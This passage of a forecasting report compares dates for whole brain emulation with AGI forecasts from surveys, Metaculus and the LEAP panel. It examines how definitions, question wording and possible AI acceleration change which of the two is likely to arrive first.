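| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
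| Metaculus | July 2026 | One AI system passes a fixed set of tests | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | An AI company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | Mid-2028 (not AGI) |

Two other sources give dates near the early end of this range. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. In the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031, though the poll is too small to be strong evidence.

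### Pairing dates made in the same years

The next table compares each emulation estimate with AGI forecasts from about the same time. For 2025 and 2026, it includes both the Metaculus date of 2032 and the LEAP experts' date of 2050, because the choice between them can change whether emulation comes before or after AGI.

| Made | Emulation estimate | What counts as success | Emulation date | AGI date | Emulation compared with AGI |
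|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | McIntyre, Oxfordshire workshop | Upload of a human brain | 2028 | 2047 | 19 years earlier |
| 2023 | Workshop group on glia | Complete computational model of the brain | about 2073 | 2047 | 26 years later |
| 2024 | Berkeley workshop, activity-trained | Human model fitted to recordings, probably a simulation | 2031 | 2042 | 11 years earlier |
| 2024 | Berkeley workshop, wiring-based | Running model built from a human connectome | 2039 | 2042 | 3 years earlier |
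| 2024 | Neuroscientists' median | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | 2125 | 2042 | 83 years later |
| 2025 | Metaculus | Full emulation of a human brain | 2073 | 2032 / 2050 | 41 / 23 years later |
| 2026 | Schons, optimistic | Generic human emulation | late 2040s | 2032 / 2050 | about 15 years later / about the same time |
| 2026 | Schons, with error bars | Generic human emulation | late 2060s to late 2090s | 2032 / 2050 | about 35–65 / 18–48 years later |
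| 2026 | Allen Institute | Human emulation, "a few decades away" | 2046–2066 | 2032 / 2050 | 14–34 years later / 4 years earlier to 16 years later |
| 2026 | Wissner-Gross of Eon, as reported | Moving a mind to the cloud | 2031–2036 | 2032 / 2050 | about the same time / 14–19 years earlier |

The workshop dates of 2028, 2031 and 2039 are earlier than AI researchers' forecasts for AGI only because workshop participants estimated how fast emulation could go if everything were funded and worked. AI researchers forecast when AGI would arrive in the ordinary course of science. Many participants also expected AGI sooner than AI researchers did. David Dalrymple planned for advanced AI by 2033, six years before the 2039 date for wiring-based emulation.

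The two Metaculus dates make a better comparison because both come from forecasters on the same site who try to allow for delays and lack of funding. The dates are 41 years apart, though few forecasters seem to update their emulation estimates.

Whether AGI comes before Schons's optimistic date for emulation depends on the AGI forecast. His date is about 15 years after the Metaculus forecast but matches the LEAP experts' median. The LEAP comparison is between an optimistic date and a median, though, and the midpoint of Schons's whole range is more than 20 years after the panel's date.

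Comparing the 10% dates gives a similar result. In 2023, AI researchers gave AGI a 10% chance by 2027. In 2024, the median neuroscientist gave human brain emulation a 10% chance by 2075, 48 years later.

Medians don't show how likely emulation is to come first. Even the fairly early forecast on Astral Codex Ten leaves a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045. If that happened and emulation went as well as Schons hopes, the two could arrive within a few years of each other. But if AI stalled until 2045, it would also give neuroscientists less help with tracing and modelling. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

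### How definitions and conditions change the order

The comparison depends on how AGI is defined. The surveyed AI researchers also estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. In December 2024 their 50% date for this was 2098, according to Portfolio, 56 years later than their date for machines that can do every task. Schons's optimistic date is about 50 years before 2098, the Metaculus date for emulation is 25 years before it, and only the neuroscientists' date of 2125 is later.

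This reversal isn't good evidence that emulation will come first. A machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues found an even larger difference in 2023 (2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations) and say they don't know what explains it. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then think of a job that would be among the last to go, which may have made them think of obstacles. Since two such similar questions can produce dates this far apart, a gap of ten or twenty years between an AGI date and an emulation date is weak evidence of which will come first.

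The dates also depend on how the surveys asked for them. The AI researchers' survey gave half its respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. In 2023, those who named a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, or about 2040. Those who gave a probability put it 34 years away, or about 2057.

The neuroscientists only had to name years, so the fairest comparison is with the AI researchers who did the same. Their 2023 estimate for AGI is 2040 rather than 2047, which widens the gap with emulation. If neuroscientists react to the wording in the same way, asking them for probabilities would have produced a date later than 2125.

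The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they need adjusting. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance of it by 2050 given that it comes before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The year in which AGI becomes more likely than not is therefore somewhat later than 2050. This correction is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

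By itself, the correction would put Schons's optimistic date a few years ahead of AGI. But his date also depends on success with a small brain first and funding throughout. Removing those conditions would move his date later too, probably by more than the correction moves the AGI date.

Definitions can't explain all the disagreement about AGI. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than one that requires machines to do every task. Yet its experts gave a date eight years later than the one AI researchers had given sixteen months earlier. The two groups must disagree about how fast AI is progressing.

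*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, also shows that a panel's median can hide wide disagreement. In a 2025 survey of the LEAP experts, a quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The review warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field. Workshops on brain emulation may do the same, so both sets of dates could be too early.

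### Which dates have moved more since 2020

AI researchers' AGI forecasts moved much earlier between 2022 and 2024. Their date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. (Some sources give 2059 for the 2022 survey because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported a wait of 36.6 years.) The date then moved to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, a shift of about 18 years in two and a half years. The date for automating all occupations moved 66 years earlier over the same period, from 2164 to 2098.

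Part of this may reflect a change of mood after the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that the main AGI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, respondents seem to have changed their minds about AGI much more than about the particular skills it would need.

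Since 2020, nobody has repeatedly surveyed a large group about human emulation, so there is no series equivalent to the AGI forecasts. The Metaculus date moved later by eight months in the autumn of 2025. The introductory article *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* still quotes Sandberg's median of 2064, from 2014.

If the emulation date stays fixed at 2064, the gap grows only because AGI forecasts have moved earlier. The forecast date for AGI was four years before 2064 in the 2022 survey, 22 years before it in the 2024 survey, and about 31 years before it on Metaculus in July 2026.

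Schons's estimate has moved earlier since 2023 by as much as any AI researcher's, mostly because mapping became cheaper. A repeat of the neuroscientists' survey might therefore produce earlier dates than in 2024. But to match the shift in the AI researchers' survey since 2022, the neuroscientists' median would have to move nearly two decades earlier, and it would still be later than 2100.

### How soon emulation could follow AGI

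If AGI comes first, the more useful question is how quickly it could produce an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, tries to answer this step by step. The memo takes most of its facts from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and djbinder used an AI model for many of the calculations.

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, or between 2031 and 2036. The memo puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest if AGI doesn't arrive first, and concludes that there is "essentially no overlap" between the two. That is true of the likely range but not of the whole one, because 20 years from 2026 is 2046. The memo also assumes that funding stays modest. Its author thinks that spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation forward,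 but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI.

The memo then supposes that AGI arrives tomorrow and soon leads to superintelligence, AI far better than any person. Proofreading becomes almost free, and AI designs the experiments. What remains is work on living cells and brain tissue, most of which has to happen in sequence:

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
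| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Technicians scan a brain, and researchers emulate it, compare it with a mouse's behaviour and correct mistakes |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Technicians prepare and image the tissue on many machines at once |
| Total | 7–20 months | |

djbinder's minimum of about six months is slightly lower than the sum of the steps. It assumes that simulations replace most of the experiments and everything works the first time, and djbinder considers more than a year more realistic. The memo's summary allows for "several years". If this argument is right, emulation would follow superintelligence by roughly one to three years, and AGI in 2032 could lead to a human emulation in the mid-2030s.

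The first step is the longest because the memo requires an emulation that can learn, while the minimum standard in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* doesn't require learning. Neuroscientists understand how a neuron responds within milliseconds much better than how synapses change over hours and days, which depends on proteins, genes, hormones and sleep. Without those changes, an emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. It might resemble the original person under the long-term influence of a drug if the rules for those changes were slightly wrong.

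djbinder believes that Schons's late-2040s date is for an emulation with fixed synapses. This may be unfair, since Schons lists activity-driven changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include. If the memo is right, though, an emulation that can learn would come later than his date.

### Doubts about the one-year estimate

The scan is the most doubtful of the three steps. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years, even with a fast microscope design that nobody has yet made sharp enough. Finishing in two to four months would require running 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes at once. The memo assumes that factories can build them while other teams study neurons, and allows roughly $10 billion for the equipment. If a new microscope took two years to design and mass-produce, that alone would double the more realistic estimate of about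 a year.

Testing could also take longer than the table allows. Researchers can compare a mouse emulation with a real mouse over a few days fairly quickly, but checking whether it learns and ages normally over a year would take longer. A human emulation could run at about five times real time by the memo's estimate, so simulating one year would take about ten weeks. Each serious error would mean repeating the test. djbinder accepts that a cautious project might also want to emulate monkeys before scanning a person.

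The memo's one to three years start at superintelligence, which many AI researchers expect to come long after AGI. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Grace and colleagues also found a median chance of 20% that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years, and 80% within thirty. If those answers are right, the memo's one to three years could begin a decade or more after AGI.

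This helps to explain why Metaculus forecasters were so much more sceptical. In December 2024, their median estimate of the chance of mind uploading within five years of AGI was 1.5%. The memo's schedule would fit comfortably into those five years if superintelligence followed AGI quickly and somebody funded the project immediately. Their estimate seems too low given how quickly some people expect AI to improve, but the memo doesn't show that uploading within five years is likely.

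The memo also implies that neuroscientists can do little now to shorten the wait after AGI. djbinder estimates that all the field's work until AGI would save about two weeks if AGI is three years away, and three months if it is twenty years away. These are guesses, based on the reasoning that advanced AI would quickly redo or overtake most of the earlier work. The participants in the Foresight Institute workshops hoped that a concerted effort could produce emulations in time to make AGI safer. On the memo's account, that effort would have to finish before AGI arrived.

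### How much of the work AI can speed up

Schons anticipates the objection that his dates ignore AI. He expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that these gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps, where each step depends on earlier ones and can fail. Chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue work can go, and the people who do it well learned by hand over years or decades. Equipment is expensive, and research on human brains raises ethical questions that take time to settle.

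He and djbinder therefore agree about which work AI can't hurry. They disagree about how much of it there is, and a simple calculation shows what that does to the dates. Let A be the year of AGI and E the year in which emulation would arrive without its help. Suppose that a share f of the remaining time can't be shortened at all, and that AI makes the rest s times faster. Emulation then arrives in the year

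A + (E − A) × (f + (1 − f)/s).

The table sets A to 2033, the rounded Metaculus date, and s to 10. It uses 2048 for Schons's optimistic date, and 2068 and 2098 for the ends of his error bars.

| Share of the remaining time that AI can't shorten | From 2048 | From 2068 | From 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2036 | 2040 | 2045 |
| 50% | 2041 | 2052 | 2069 |
| 90% | 2047 | 2065 | 2092 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and they probably exaggerate the effect, because Schons had already considered help from AI when he chose his dates. But they show that AI would matter most if emulation turns out to be hard. With half the time fixed, the optimistic date moves seven years earlier, while the latest date moves 29 years earlier. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, as the LEAP experts expect, it can't affect the optimistic date.

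The memo's schedule is close to the top row of the table. It requires one to two years after AGI, so only about 7–13% of the 15 years that remain until 2048 is fixed. Schons gives no percentage, but his argument fits the lower rows better.

The best available test is the project to record and map the brain of a single zebrafish larva, and it gives some support to both. According to Schons, the team needed hundreds of attempts over about five years to record a fish's brain activity and then scan the same brain. AI could have planned those attempts better but could not have sped up the biology or the chemistry. Yet the most laborious part of the project was proofreading, which AI is already speeding up. For a human brain, which nobody has preserved, cut and imaged at this resolution, a fixed share of 10% looks too low, but 90% looks too high.

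People take time to adopt even useful AI. A forecast on Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of such work, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will. Brain-tissue laboratories might be slower than most offices to adopt AI, because they would need robots as well as software.

AGI could also delay emulation by removing a reason to pay for it. Jacob Cannell, who spoke at the 2023 Foresight Institute workshop, argued that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more than AGI. The memo puts the cost of running one human emulation at $20,000–80,000 an hour, far more than a person's wages, so an emulation wouldn't count as high-level machine intelligence, which has to be cheaper than human workers. Companies that had AGI would have no reason to buy emulated labour,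 so the money would have to come from people who want emulations for medicine, research or their own survival.
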